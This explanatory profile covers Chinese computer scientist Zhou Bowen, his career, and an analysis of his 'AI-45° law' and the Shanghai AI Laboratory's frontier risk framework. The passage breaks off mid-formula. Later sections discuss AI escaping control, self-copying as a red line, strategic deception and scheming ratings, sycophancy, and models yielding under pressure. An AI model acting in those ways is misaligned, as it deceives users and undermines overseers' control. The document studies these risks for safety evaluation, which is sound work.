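# Zhou Bowen: from IBM, JD.com and Frontis to the Shanghai AI Laboratory and the AI-45° law

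## From IBM and JD.com to Frontis and the Shanghai AI Laboratory, 2003–2024

Zhou Bowen (周伯文, or Bowen Zhou on his English-language papers) is a Chinese computer scientist and the director and chief scientist of the Shanghai AI Laboratory, a state-backed research institute. He worked at IBM in the United States from 2003 to 2017, then ran artificial intelligence at the Chinese online retailer JD.com until 2021. After that he founded a start-up, Frontis, and in 2024 he took over the laboratory. People who work on AI safety know him mainly for the "AI-45° law", his principle that the safety of AI systems should rise at the same rate as their abilities.

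His views matter largely because of the post he holds. MERICS, a Berlin institute for China studies, describes Zhou in its *Profile* of the laboratory as a proponent of very powerful AI who also wants strong guardrails around it. His staff build advanced models, publish safety tests of such models, and lead Chinese work on standards for them. MERICS notes that large technology companies drive AI development in the United States, while state-backed laboratories like this one are among the frontrunners in China.

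Readers need some vocabulary to follow Zhou. A large language model is an AI system trained on very large amounts of text to predict and produce language; ChatGPT runs on one. Capability means what a system can do, and researchers usually measure it by scores on tasks. Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is AI that matches people across most intellectual tasks. Frontier AI means the most capable general-purpose models at a given time. Alignment means making a system's behaviour fit human intentions and values. A model can be highly capable and poorly aligned, for instance if it can write a working cyberattack and will do so for anyone who asks.

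The Chinese word *anquan* (安全) covers both safety, meaning that a system does no harm through fault or accident, and security, meaning that it withstands attackers, so translators have to choose between them. Zhou likes to cite the official policy of 统筹发展和安全, as 黄 (2026) reported in *WAIC大咖说* from an interview with him. In English, that phrase can become "coordinating development and security", which suggests national defence, or "coordinating development and safety", which suggests product testing. In Zhou's technical work, *anquan* usually has the broad meaning of how reliably a system avoids harm, whether or not somebody is trying to cause it.

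### IBM, 2003–2017

Zhou earned his first degree at the University of Science and Technology of China, a master's at the Chinese Academy of Sciences and a doctorate in electrical and computer engineering at the University of Colorado. According to Tsinghua University's *Bowen Zhou*, he worked at IBM from March 2003 to September 2017, rising from research scientist to director. The Shanghai Advanced Institute of Finance's *ZHOU, Bowen* also lists him as Distinguished Engineer, chief scientist of the Watson Group (IBM's AI business) and, last, director of the AI Foundations Lab at IBM's research headquarters in New York.

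He worked on spoken and written language. Two papers from the end of this period account for a good part of his academic reputation. They were written just before researchers took up the Transformer, the 2017 network design behind modern language models. They are now mainly of historical interest, because a developer today would use a large language model for either task.

*A Structured Self-attentive Sentence Embedding* (Lin, Feng et al., 2017) addressed the problem of turning a sentence of any length into an embedding, a fixed-size block of numbers that a classifier could use. Zhou was the sixth of seven authors. The first, Zhouhan Lin, did the work as an intern at IBM Watson, and the last was the deep-learning pioneer Yoshua Bengio. The common approach at the time was to have a recurrent network read the sentence word by word, then keep either its final state or the largest values across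 all its states. Lin and colleagues suspected that carrying the whole meaning from word to word was difficult and unnecessary.

Their model starts with a recurrent network (a bidirectional LSTM) that reads the sentence forwards and backwards and produces a vector of $2u$ numbers for each of the $n$ words. Stacked up, these vectors form a matrix $H$. A small second network then decides how much each word should count:

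$$A = \mathrm{softmax}\left(W_{s2}\tanh\left(W_{s1}H^{T}\right)\right), \qquad M = AH$$

Training sets the two weight matrices, $W_{s1}$ and $W_{s2}$. The softmax turns each row of scores into positive weights that add up to 1, so each of the $r$ rows of $A$ distributes attention over the sentence. Multiplying $A$ by $H$ gives $M$, whose rows are $r$ weighted averages of the word vectors. $M$ always has $r$ rows and $2u$ columns, however long the sentence is. In a restaurant review, one row could give the most weight to the words about the food, and another to the complaint about the waiter.

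Nothing so far stops all the rows from settling on the same words. The authors therefore added a penalty to the quantity that training minimises:

$$P = \left\lVert AA^{T} - I \right\rVert_F^2$$

This is the sum of the squares of all the entries of $AA^T - I$. An off-diagonal entry of $AA^T$ measures the overlap between two rows. It is 0 if they share no words and 1 if both put all their weight on the same word. A diagonal entry measures how concentrated one row is. It is 1 for a row with all its weight on one word and 0.1 for a row spread evenly over ten words. Pushing $AA^T$ towards the identity matrix $I$ therefore reduces the overlap between rows and concentrates each row on fewer words.

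The gains were real but modest. On Yelp reviews the model reached 64.21% accuracy, against 61.99% for a recurrent network without the attention step and 62.05% for a convolutional one. When it had to guess which of five age bands a Twitter user belonged to, it reached 80.45%, against 77.40% and 78.15%. The matrix $A$ also gave the authors a heat map of the words behind each embedding. (Such a map shows where the model put its weight, which is not quite the same as the reason for its verdict.)

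Zhou's official biographies disagree about how much of the Transformer comes from this paper. Tsinghua University's *Foundational AI theory and core frontier technologies* says that the Transformer adopted the paper's mechanism, while *Bowen Zhou*, by his own research group, TsinghuaC3I, says that the approach "anticipated some of the key ideas" of the later design. The group's more careful claim is more credible. Both designs apply attention within a sentence and run several patterns of attention side by side. But in a Transformer every word attends to the other words, layer after layer, with no recurrent network underneath. Lin and colleagues kept the recurrent network and applied attention once on top of it to compress the sentence. They wrote that their method was "less focused on relations between words", which are central to the Transformer. They also acknowledged earlier work on attention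 within a sentence, as well as a concurrent paper that used the same mechanism to encode questions.

The second paper, *Abstractive Text Summarization using Sequence-to-sequence RNNs and Beyond* (Nallapati, Zhou and colleagues, 2016), dealt with summaries that paraphrase an article instead of copying sentences from it. The researchers began with a machine translation network, in which an encoder reads the source and a decoder writes the output one word at a time, using attention to draw on the encoder's states. This network already beat the best existing systems on two English collections. Because a summary, unlike a translation, has to leave out most of the source, the researchers then changed the parts of the design that suited summarisation poorly.

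To help the model find the important words, they gave the encoder extra information about each one: its part of speech, whether it named a person or place, and how frequent it was in the document and in the collection at large. For long articles they added attention over sentences and combined it with attention over words. The weight of word $j$ became proportional to

$$P_w(j)\,P_s(s(j)),$$

its own weight times the weight of the sentence that contains it. If two words score equally but one sits in a sentence with weight 0.8 and the other in a sentence with weight 0.2, the first ends up counting four times as much.

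Names needed a different solution because the decoder could write only words from a vocabulary fixed in training, which often lacked the central name in a news story. Earlier systems printed a placeholder for missing words, which made summaries unreadable. Nallapati and colleagues added a switch between generating and copying words. At every step, the model computes the probability that the switch is on from its current state, the word it has just written and the part of the source it is attending to. When the switch is on, the model generates a word from the vocabulary; when it is off, the model points to a position in the article and copies the word there. The researchers saw this as a balance between faithfulness to the source and creativity. The underlying concern, that a model will invent where it should copy, has lasted much longer than their design.

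They trained on a scale that now looks tiny, using about 3.8 million examples and a single graphics processor for six to eight days. The summaries averaged around eight words. TsinghuaC3I counts more than 5,200 combined citations for this paper and a companion on summaries made of extracted sentences, and more than 3,100 for the sentence-embedding paper.

### JD.com and the trustworthy-AI survey, 2017–2021

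In September 2017 Zhou moved to JD.com as a senior vice president. According to Tsinghua University, over the next four years he was also chairman of the group's technology committee, president of its cloud and AI business, and founding dean of its AI research institute. The job involved management as much as science. The Shanghai Advanced Institute of Finance says his responsibilities across his executive career included cloud computing, connected devices, big data and AI, as well as the profit and loss of whole business lines. It names no product that his JD.com teams built, so his output there is much harder to judge than his IBM research. It also says that he won the Wu Wenjun award, a Chinese prize for AI, in December 2020, and that he has sat on the national expert committee on AI governance.

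One substantial document from JD.com bears on Zhou's later career. *Trustworthy AI* (Li, Qi and colleagues, 2021) surveys what it would take to build AI products that people have good reason to trust. All eight authors gave JD.com addresses, and Zhou was the corresponding author. They posted the survey in October 2021, about a month before he left the company, and *ACM Computing Surveys* published it in 2023. It is the earliest work on trustworthy AI in Tsinghua University's list of his selected publications.

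Li and colleagues complained that the field judged AI almost entirely by its accuracy. They set out eight further qualities: robustness, generalisation, explainability, transparency, reproducibility, fairness, privacy protection and accountability. Their examples come from commercial products: a bank customer who wants to know why a model refused a loan, a person who gets past a face-verification system by wearing glasses with a specially designed pattern, and a self-driving car whose laser beams confuse another car's sensors.

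They argued mainly that no single stage of development can secure any of these qualities. They divided the life of an AI product into data preparation, algorithm design, development, deployment and management, and sorted the known techniques by stage. To make a model robust, for example, engineers can remove poisoned examples from the training data, train the model on deliberately misleading inputs, test it in simulation, watch for attacks once it is in use and bring in auditors. A failure at any one of these points can undo the rest. Because attackers adapt and public expectations change, they wanted companies to work on trustworthiness continuously, using lessons from operation to improve data and design, in a workflow they called TrustAIOps.

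The most useful pages are on the conflicts between these goals. Training a model to resist hostile inputs tends to lower its overall accuracy, and it can clash with fairness. Publishing details of an algorithm builds trust but also helps attackers. An inappropriate explanation may lead users to rely on a system when it is wrong. A company therefore cannot count on making a product trustworthy by improving each quality separately. Li and colleagues also acknowledged that a shift from "performance-driven" to "trust-driven" AI would at first mean slower development, higher costs or both. They thought the field could not measure its progress well, because researchers seldom quantified explainability, transparency or accountability. The same problem faces anyone who wants to plot safety against capability, as Zhou would three years later.

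The survey reflects its period and its authors' employer. Because they wrote in English, they could list "security" and "safety" as separate principles, while the Chinese word *anquan* covers both. They anticipated problems with large pre-trained models. Outside companies were adapting these models with no way to audit how they had been made, and some of the models had repeated private addresses from their training text. But none of the eight qualities concerns a system escaping human control, a worry that entered Zhou's published work later.

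### Frontis, from December 2021

Tsinghua University dates the founding of Frontis (衔远科技, Xianyuan Technology) to December 2021. According to the university's *周伯文*, Zhou also returned to academia in 2022, with a chair in Tsinghua's department of electronic engineering.

Frontis used generative AI to help manufacturers decide what to make, and did not set out to build a general chatbot. According to a March 2023 report by AVCJ, a news service on Asian private equity, its software produced insights about markets and consumers and suggested product ideas based on them. Customers came from the home appliance and consumer goods industries and included the dairy company Mengniu and JD.com, Zhou's former employer. Ji (2023), in *AI Firm Xianyuan Technology Bags Hundreds of Millions of CNY*, named the main platform as ForeSight CIP, which was meant to take a client from spotting an opportunity through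 planning, design and testing to the launch. The company had built a conversational system called ProductGPT on top of this platform.

That month Frontis announced its first large investment, an angel round of hundreds of millions of yuan (tens of millions of US dollars), led by Qiming Venture Partners and joined by Matrix Partners China. The timing was good, because OpenAI had released ChatGPT in November 2022, and during 2023 so many Chinese companies announced their own language models that the Chinese press spoke of a "hundred-model war" (百模大战). Lv and Wang (2023), in *Chinese AI Startup Frontis Bags Tens of Millions of US Dollars*, named three other well-known entrepreneurs who had confirmed ChatGPT-like projects: Wang Huiwen, a co-founder of the delivery company Meituan; Wang Xiaochuan, the former head of the search company Sogou; and Li Zhifei, who ran the AI company Chumen Wenwen.

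Zhou argued that a Chinese OpenAI would have to take "a new path", in which one company owned the whole chain, from the underlying model to the application and its users, and earned money along the way. This made sense given the costs. Lv and Wang put the full cost of training GPT-3, an OpenAI model that was already well behind the state of the art, at tens of millions of dollars, about what Frontis had just raised in total. American export controls had also cut off supplies of the best Nvidia chips the previous October. Frontis could hardly outspend OpenAI on a general model, but it might sell a narrower service to manufacturers. So it entered the hundred-model war as a well-funded specialist. None of these three reports gives the size of its model or any test results, so they don't show how good it was.

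Frontis survived the rush and changed its business. In December 2025, 王 (2025) reported in *衔远大观”亮相“人工智能+”产业生态大会* that the company's chief technology officer, Zhang Kaiyan, had presented a platform at a Beijing conference for training AI agents, which carry out multi-step tasks on their own. The platform puts an agent in a simulated version of a client's work, scores what it does and improves it through reinforcement learning, which rewards better results. The company compares this to a wind tunnel. It regards the simulated environment as the hard part to copy, because it can keep producing training data after existing data runs out.

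Frontis later worked with a large state-owned construction company to build an agent that drafts project schedules, which it said cut planning time by 70%. With China's national centre for protein science, it built an agent that it said analyses biological data ten times as fast as people do. The company also said that 25% to 30% of the hypotheses this agent generated were as original and plausible as a graduate student's. A third agent plans international freight routes. The figures are Frontis's own, from a conference talk, and 王 cites no outside check on them.

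The public record does not settle whether Zhou still manages anything at Frontis or owns part of it. 王 credits him with the company's guiding idea, the fusion of general and specialised ability, but mentions him only as its founder. Tsinghua University lists "Founder" as a current position, and TsinghuaC3I still used the title in August 2026, but a founder keeps that title even after leaving the company. Frontis's revenue and any funding after 2023 are also unclear from the public record.

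### The Shanghai AI Laboratory

Zhou took over the laboratory in 2024, four years after it opened. MERICS classes it as one of China's "New R&D Institutes", a type of state-backed research body, and credits it with excellent resources and the ability to attract leading researchers. 范 and 江 (2026), in *上海人工智能实验室主任周伯文：中国在全球AI治理中展现大国担当*, call it part of China's national strategic strength in science and technology. Its funding therefore comes at least partly from the state, but neither source gives a budget or says how much comes from the central government, the city of Shanghai or anyone else.

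The laboratory's two names can cause confusion. In July 2026, 黄 called Zhou chief scientist of Pujiang Laboratory (浦江实验室). Two days later, 范 and 江 gave him the same title at the Shanghai AI Laboratory, in a report on interviews at the same conference in which he used the same comparisons. labindex's undated directory entry *Zhou Bowen (周伯文)* abbreviates the Shanghai AI Laboratory as "PJLab". In practice, both names refer to one institution under Zhou, although they may have separate legal meanings that none of these sources explains.

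The laboratory differs from a company most clearly in its definition of success. Zhou told 范 and 江 that a special centre there lets young researchers pursue unpopular and uncertain ideas without a long application, and gives the chosen ideas extra computing power and staff. A project may grow into one of the laboratory's main programmes or lead to a commercial product. It may also show that an approach does not work, which Zhou counts as a success because others then don't need to try it, though investors in a start-up like Frontis would see it differently. He also described committees of younger scientists who decide on research directions and resources in each field, and a doctoral student whose team outgrew those of senior colleagues. This is a director's flattering account of his own institution, but the incentives he describes differ from those of a firm that has to keep its customers.

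The laboratory's best-known products are its Intern models. Their Chinese name, *Shusheng* (书生), means an old-style scholar. Zhou explained to 范 and 江 that he has in mind an all-rounder skilled in music, chess, calligraphy and painting, rather than someone who has only crammed the set texts for the imperial examinations. Tsinghua University describes two families of models. InternVL (2022–2025) handles images as well as text, and Intern-S (2025–2026) is for scientific work in fields such as chemistry, materials and the life sciences. Both are open-source, so outsiders can download and build on them. The university credits both families to teams led by Zhou, but this cannot be quite right for the earliest InternVL work, which began about two years before he arrived.

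The laboratory's founding director was Tang Xiao'ou, a computer-vision researcher who also co-founded the facial-recognition company SenseTime. Tang died in December 2023, and Zhou succeeded him the following year. labindex connects the two events but does not explain who chose Zhou or why. His research record, experience running a large AI business and professorship at Tsinghua made him an obvious candidate on paper.

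Sources disagree on when Zhou was appointed. Tsinghua University gives the date as 1 April 2024, while MERICS says he has headed the laboratory "since July". Tsinghua's date is more trustworthy because the university employs him, but it is probably exact only to the month, since every date in its list of his jobs falls on the first of a month. MERICS most likely counted from his first big public appearance in the role, a speech at the World Artificial Intelligence Conference in Shanghai that July, which it calls "inaugural". In the speech, Zhou argued that too little of the money going into AI was reaching safety research.

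## The AI-45° law: what Zhou proposed in 2024 and whether it holds up

Zhou gave the speech on 4 July 2024, the opening day of the World Artificial Intelligence Conference (WAIC). *探索人工智能45°平衡律*, a newspaper account published the same day (郜, 叶 et al., 2024), reports that he began with the public's worries about AI. People worried most about leaked data, privacy and copyright, then about forgery and disinformation, then about bias and jobs. Some feared that AI would escape human control, as in films. Zhou thought most of these dangers were still potential, but he took them seriously. He cited a May 2023 open letter in which hundreds of scientists and public figures ranked the risks of AI alongside those of pandemics and nuclear war.

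Zhou blamed the worries on lopsided development. He drew a graph with capability, which was growing exponentially, on the horizontal axis and safety on the vertical axis. Safety work consisted of techniques such as red-teaming (deliberate attempts to make a model misbehave), safety labels, guardrails and evaluations. He complained that this work was scattered and fragmented, and that it came only after developers had built the model. He called AI "lame" (跛脚), with one leg shorter than the other. He attributed the imbalance to lower investment in safety research, which had less computing power, fewer talented people and weaker commercial backing, and was less systematic. The newspaper account gives no figures for this gap.

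Zhou called his remedy the "AI-45° balance law" (AI-45°平衡律), though the English name usually drops the word "balance". Under this law, safety and performance should advance roughly along a 45° line on his graph over the long run. Short-term fluctuations are acceptable, but development should not stay below the line for long. Nor should it stay above the line for long, because that would hold back progress and industrial use. An English version of the speech in Xinhua Silk Road's *"AI-45° Law" balances safety, performance for sustainable global AI development* (2025) blurs this last point by making it seem that being on either side hinders industry. *R²AI* (Sun, Wang and colleagues, 2025), which Zhou co-wrote, separates the two dangers: too long below the line raises the risk of catastrophe, while time above it may stall innovation needlessly.

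Neither account of the speech gives a length for "short-term". Zhou also asked for a technical approach that puts safety first while letting performance grow, which fits awkwardly with a limit on both sides of the line. If safety really comes first, a year above the line, with safety ahead, is a much smaller mistake than a year below it. The laboratory has kept the symmetrical version. *Physical AI* (October 2026), its monograph on robots and other machines that act in the physical world, again allows short-term fluctuation and holds that neither safety nor performance should persistently outpace the other.

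### The December 2024 paper

That December, Zhou and three colleagues at the laboratory set out the idea for researchers in *Towards AI-45° Law* (Yang, Lu and colleagues, 2024). They kept the two axes and the permitted deviation, used "crippled AI" for systems whose safety trails their capability, and added two kinds of warning to the graph.

The first is the red line, a threshold beyond which a system could cause catastrophic or irreversible harm, for example by copying itself out of its developers' reach. On the graph, the red-line region lies at the lower right, where capability is high and safety is low. The yellow line comes earlier. When a system crosses it, its developers should test it more strictly and add safeguards before going further. A model that can explain published biology might need only routine tests. If it begins to help novices with laboratory steps they could not manage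 alone, it has reached the kind of point where a yellow line belongs, well before it can help anyone make a weapon.

These lines are easier to use than the diagonal because a tester can check whether a model copies itself without first deciding how many points of safety equal one point of capability. The laboratory built its later risk framework on the lines for specific dangers.

The word "law" can mislead. In machine learning it usually means a curve fitted to data, such as a scaling law, which predicts how a model's errors fall as computing power increases. Yang and colleagues called the AI-45° law a "guiding principle" and left empirical validation to future work. Finding models far below the 45° line does not refute it, because Zhou's complaint is that models are there. A better test is whether a developer could use it to tell if a project is on course.

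### The causal ladder

The speech and the paper also describe a scheme for following the AI-45° law, called the Causal Ladder of Trustworthy AGI. Zhou presented it as one of several possible routes, so a reader can accept either the law or the ladder without the other.

The name honours Judea Pearl, a computer scientist known for his work on cause and effect, who distinguished three kinds of causal question. For a drug, the questions are whether patients who take it recover more often (association), what would happen if doctors gave it to everyone (intervention), and whether a particular patient who took it and recovered would have recovered anyway (counterfactual). Answering the first does not settle the second, because the patients who take the drug may have been healthier to begin with. Yang and colleagues sorted safety methods into three corresponding layers.

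Methods in the lowest layer, approximate alignment, make a model's usual behaviour resemble what people want. Supervised fine-tuning is the standard example. Developers collect requests $x$ with good answers $y$, and adjust the model's parameters $\theta$ to reduce

$$L(\theta) = -\sum_t \log p_\theta(y_t \mid x, y_{<t}),$$

where $p_\theta$ is the probability that the model gives to each successive word of the good answer. If the examples include refusals to explain how to make a poison, the model becomes more likely to refuse similar requests. It has learned to associate a type of request with a type of reply, and an attacker may get round this with unfamiliar wording.

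In the intervenable layer, people can investigate what causes a system's behaviour and change that behaviour. Mechanistic interpretability, the study of the computations inside a network, belongs to this layer. For example, researchers might find that one group of units becomes active whenever a model is about to deceive a user. To test whether this correlation is causal, they can switch the group off and run the same request again. If the deception stops while everything else works as before, they have evidence that those units helped cause it, and a way to control it.

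The top layer, reflectable, is for systems that examine their own conduct. A model checks its actions against its understanding of human values and keeps improving that understanding, a process Yang and colleagues called value reflection. For example, an assistant asked to free up disk space might realize that deleting a certain folder would destroy the only copy of a family's photographs, and ask first. This layer is the counterfactual rung because the model has to reason about something it has not done.

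Besides the layers, which classify methods, the paper defines five levels of trustworthiness for whole systems: perception, reasoning, decision-making, autonomy and collaboration. In a hospital, for example, staff could trust a first-level system to read a scan correctly. At the second level, they could trust the reasoning steps behind its diagnosis, and at the third, its choice of treatment. A fourth-level system could run part of a ward for days without approval for each action, and a fifth-level system could work reliably with doctors and other AI systems.

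Yang and colleagues put o1, the first of OpenAI's "reasoning models", released in September 2024, at the second level. o1 worked through a problem in a long chain of intermediate steps before it answered, and it could use those steps to consider whether an answer was safe. That took it past perception, but its main job was still to answer questions, not to make consequential decisions or work unattended. Yang and colleagues also thought that o1 extended at least partly into the reflectable layer, the top of the three. The two claims are compatible, since a system can use an advanced safety method and still be trusted only with modest tasks. In July, before o1 came out, Zhou had told his audience that most work was still in the first layer, with some attempts at the second.

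An essay in the newsletter Logogram, *What do Chinese scientists think about risks from AI?*, credits Zhou with supporting one of the largest and best groups of safety researchers in China, but questions how the ladder sorts techniques. Its author asks why machine unlearning, which removes unwanted knowledge or behaviour from a model, is in the lowest layer while reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) is one layer up. In RLHF, people compare a model's answers, a second model learns to predict their preferences, and developers train the first model to earn high scores from the second. Both techniques often amount to adjusting a model until bad outputs become rarer, so it is hard to see why they belong in different layers.

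Zhou's own group seems to have had trouble deciding where RLHF belongs on the ladder. In the July speech he put alignment with human preferences on the first rung. The December paper put RLHF on the second. Sun and colleagues, who extended the ladder to five rungs in 2025, moved it back to the lowest, beside supervised fine-tuning. That answers the essay's objection, whether or not they had read it. But the boundary between association and intervention is still unclear, because they also put activation steering, which changes a model's internal state directly, on the lowest rung and left interventions on internal circuits on the second.

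The essay's author makes two further complaints about how the paper sorts its entries. The diagram presents "counterfactual interpretability" as a more advanced form of mechanistic interpretability, although the term usually refers to techniques for explaining older kinds of machine learning. And some entries, such as scalable oversight (ways for people to supervise systems more capable than themselves), are research goals rather than usable tools. The fairest defence is that a ladder of this kind surveys a whole field, which can include goals that nobody has reached.

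The more serious objection is that the framework "does not provide a detailed plan" for safe AGI and only points to research that could help. A position paper does not have to contain such a plan, and Sun and colleagues later proposed a partial one, which is to start with a system that is verifiably within a safety margin, allow only upgrades that keep it there, and stop to rebuild it if it falls outside the margin. Someone still has to define and measure that margin, and the 45° diagonal has the same problem.

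### What 45° would measure

Invented numbers show the problem. Suppose that over a year a system's capability score rises from 40 to 60 and its safety score from 40 to 50. The angle of its path is

$$\theta = \arctan\frac{\Delta S}{\Delta C} = \arctan\frac{10}{20} \approx 27^\circ,$$

where $\Delta S$ is the gain in safety and $\Delta C$ the gain in capability. By Zhou's principle, safety is falling behind. Now let the testers mark safety out of 200 instead of 100. The same system goes from 80 to 100, a gain of 20, and its path is at exactly 45°. Nothing about the system has changed. Multiplying the safety scores by $k$ multiplies the slope by $k$, so a suitable scale can put any system whose two scores are both rising on a 45° path.

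The starting point is also a problem. Suppose a second system begins with a capability of 60 and a safety of 30, and gains 10 points on each. It too follows a 45° path, but its safety stays 30 points below its capability. This system satisfies the law if only the rate of progress matters, but not if systems must stay near the diagonal itself. Zhou's phrase "along" 45° suggests the first reading, while Sun and colleagues' warning about dips below the line suggests the second. A developer therefore needs an agreed starting point as well as agreed scales, and Yang and colleagues did not supply either.

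Comparing percentage growth avoids the dependence on units but can hide a persistent gap between capability and safety. The first system's capability grew by 50% and its safety by 25%, whichever marking scale the testers use. The second system's capability grew by 17% and its safety by 33%, so its safety counts as improving faster even though the gap between the two stayed at 30 points. Percentages also need a meaningful zero, and it is hard to say what zero safety would be.

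This difficulty also affects the evidence for the imbalance. Sun and colleagues reproduced outside data in which leading models scored much higher on capability than on safety, and took this as a sign that safety had lagged. Safety may have lagged, but a model could also score 90 on a set of exams and 70 on a set of safety tests just because the safety tests were harder.

An agreed scale isn't close either. *How Should AI Safety Benchmarks Benchmark Safety?* (2026), a review of about 210 safety benchmarks, found that only 38% based their definitions or measures on an established framework, regulation or social standard. About two-thirds tested only single exchanges with a model, although people increasingly use models for long tasks. According to *Between Rigor and Reality* (2026), a study of the people who develop these benchmarks, agreement is hard partly because what counts as safe depends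 on values and context, whereas capability questions often have a definite right answer.

The best reply is that a rough principle can be useful without units. If a laboratory gives nearly all its computing power to capability and its safety team can't test each model before release, the imbalance is clear without calculating an angle. So the law works as an argument about effort, which one can count in staff and computing time, even though it doesn't work as a measurement.

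### When safety scores rise by themselves

Even with agreed units, a safety score might rise only because the model has become more capable. To test for this, Ren, Basart and colleagues (2024), in *Safetywashing*, collected the scores of several dozen language models on a range of capability tests. They extracted the single dimension along which the models differed most, which explained about 70% of the variation, and used each model's position on it as a general capability score. They then measured the correlation between the models' ranking on each safety test and their ranking on capability, where 1 means the same order and −1 the reverse.

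Scores on about half of the safety tests largely tracked capability. The correlation was 0.82 for a test of ethical knowledge and 0.81 for TruthfulQA, which checks whether models repeat common misconceptions. Developers can raise such scores just by training a bigger model and then advertise the result as progress on safety, which the paper calls safetywashing. On other tests, safety fell as capability rose. More capable models were more sycophantic, meaning more prone to tell users what they want to hear (−0.67), and less safe on tests of knowledge useful for biological, chemical and cyber weapons (between −0.81 and −0.88).

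This is a bigger problem for the AI-45° law than units, because the choice of test can change the direction of a company's path as well as its steepness. If the vertical axis measures ethical knowledge, a company can move up the diagonal without doing any safety work. If it measures weapons knowledge, the same company's models move down towards the red region as they improve.

Ren and colleagues' models are now old, and later results are mixed. *PropensityBench* (2025), which tests whether models will use dangerous tools, found almost no correlation (about 0.10) between safety and general ability. In *LPS-Bench* (2026), a test of agents that operate computers, more capable models tended to be safer, but the comparison excluded runs in which the agent failed to carry out the task. *Safety, or Just Capability?* (2026), which examined agent-safety tests, found a correlation of −0.45 between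 capability and its misalignment measure in 21 models, but only −0.16 when the set grew to 40. Among models from the same developer, the correlations averaged near zero. Models of similar ability from different developers differed in safety, which suggests that developers' choices matter a good deal.

*HEARSAYBENCH* (2026), which tests how models handle human rights in people's actual circumstances, allows a rough calculation of Zhou's angle for recent systems. From Claude Sonnet 4.6 to the stronger Claude Opus 4.8, capability rose by 0.71 points and safety fell by 0.09, an angle of about −7°. From Gemini 3 Flash to Gemini 3.1 Pro, capability rose by 0.61 points and safety by 0.11, an angle of about 10°. The warning about units applies here too, but both angles are far from the 45° that would represent balanced progress on this test.

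Zhou's laboratory found something similar in its July 2025 risk report, *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice*. The most capable models often had lower safety scores on biological risks, and a model's dangerous knowledge seemed unrelated to its tendency to refuse. On balance, the later work supports Zhou's premise that safety does not reliably come with capability, but it also makes his graph harder to draw. Ren and colleagues recommended that anyone who publishes a safety test report its correlation with capability, and that designers look for tests whose scores do not closely track capability. A version of the law built on such tests would at least be hard to satisfy by scaling alone.

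### Does safety need balancing at all?

Zeng Yi, a professor at Renmin University who chairs the World Internet Conference's AI committee, rejects the view that development and safety need balancing (平衡, the word in the Chinese name of Zhou's law). In an interview at the conference's November 2026 summit in Wuzhen, which 刘 (2026) reported in *乌镇声音*, he said they should advance together because research had shown that a model can become highly safe with no real loss in its ability to solve problems. He said that on safety one can have both the fish and the bear's paw, contrary to the Chinese philosopher Mencius's saying. Zeng was answering a common opinion, not the 2024 paper, and did not mention Zhou.

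Much of this is compatible with Zhou's position, since Zhou also wants both to rise. A paper from his laboratory gives Zeng some support. *SafeWork-R1* (2025) reports that a model trained for safety and reasoning together improved on its base model by an average of 13.45% across seven general tests, though the reasoning training could account for much of that gain. But the survey Zhou co-wrote at JD.com found that training models to resist hostile inputs tends to reduce their accuracy. Any loss in capability probably varies with the method, and Zeng's claim is too general for the evidence he gave in the interview.

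Zhou's complaint about investment would still hold even if Zeng is right that a highly safe model can solve as many problems as an unsafe one, because making a model safe takes research staff and computing power that a company could have used to improve capability. The two men disagree about the upper limit. Zhou warned against staying above 45° for long because he thought too much safety would hold back development and industry. If Zeng is right, the main remaining reason for that limit is the staff and computing power that safety research requires.

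## How the laboratory tried to apply the law, 2025–2026

Zhou later turned his complaint about late safety work into a slogan, saying that developers should "make safe AI" by building in safety during development, rather than "make AI safe" by adding filters and refusals to a finished model. Sun and colleagues describe making safe AI as building systems that are safe by construction. They add that safety has to keep adapting as a system becomes more capable, because earlier guarantees go out of date.

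In 2026 Zhou made this argument in *China Cyberspace*, the official magazine of the Cyberspace Administration of China, the country's internet regulator. Trivium China, a firm that follows Chinese policy, reports in *Policy advisor criticizes AI safety practices* (2026) that he wrote that China needs to stop treating safety as an afterthought, because companies build models first and add guardrails later. He had made the same complaint in his July 2024 speech.

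By then his laboratory had been trying to apply the law for about a year. In July 2025 it released a framework for rating the dangers of advanced models, a report that applied the framework, and a model trained to become safer and more capable at the same time.

### The risk framework

The laboratory wrote the Frontier AI Risk Management Framework with Concordia AI, which Tse, Galeev and colleagues (2026), in *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework*, describe as an independent social enterprise working on AI safety and governance. (Their own document is a separate framework, for models that anyone can download, which Concordia wrote with the Chinese developer Z.AI.)

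Assessors identify a risk by looking at the environment in which a model would operate, the source of the threat, and the capability that the harm would require. *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice*, the July 2025 report, applies this method to cyberattacks. The environment might be a network of more than 50 hijacked computers, or a government's sealed-off facility with a private stock of unknown software flaws. The source might be a criminal who wants to attack more targets for less money, or a state-sponsored group. The capability includes knowledge of computer security and general skill in coding, reasoning and tool use.

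This analysis sets the red lines, which are outcomes that nobody should accept, and the yellow lines, which are concrete scenarios that could lead to them. On its website, AI45Lab, the laboratory's safety project also lists scales for severity and likelihood and recommends repeating the assessment periodically.

The lines divide models into three zones. Developers can put a green model into routine use as long as they keep monitoring it. For a yellow model, they must strengthen safeguards and control deployment, which could mean offering the model only to vetted customers. If a model is red, they must suspend development, deployment or both until they have reduced the risk enough. The laboratory can't impose these rules on other companies, such as OpenAI or Alibaba, so its ratings of their models are only advice.

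### The first ratings, July 2025

The laboratory tested 18 models that were available by 10 July 2025, and none reached a red zone. Eight of the models came from the Chinese companies DeepSeek and Alibaba, and ten from Meta, Mistral, Anthropic, Google and OpenAI.

| Risk area | Where the models fell |
|---|---|
| Cyber offence | All green |
| Uncontrolled AI research and development | All green |
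| Self-replication | Most green, some reasoning models yellow |
| Strategic deception and scheming | Most green, some reasoning models yellow |
| Persuasion and manipulation | Most yellow |
| Biological and chemical risks | Yellow not ruled out for most |
| Collusion between AI systems | Not rated |

The researchers left collusion unrated because it depends on how several systems interact, which can't be judged from a single model's capability. They noticed that newer models tended to have lower safety scores on cyber offence, persuasion and collusion. These models are now obsolete, so the ratings are mainly useful as a record of how the laboratory applied its rules.

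They also show how much a zone depends on judgement. About 83% of the models gave way when testers pressed them to contradict their own stated beliefs, yet most were still rated green for deception. That may be right, since lying under pressure in a test is very different from deceiving developers unprompted. But the assessors had to decide how much dishonesty counts as an early warning, and others could have set the yellow threshold lower.

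The report also needed a capability score, the horizontal axis of Zhou's graph. The researchers rescaled the results of each test so that the weakest model got 0 and the strongest 1:

$$s^{\text{norm}} = \frac{s - s_{\min}}{s_{\max} - s_{\min}}$$

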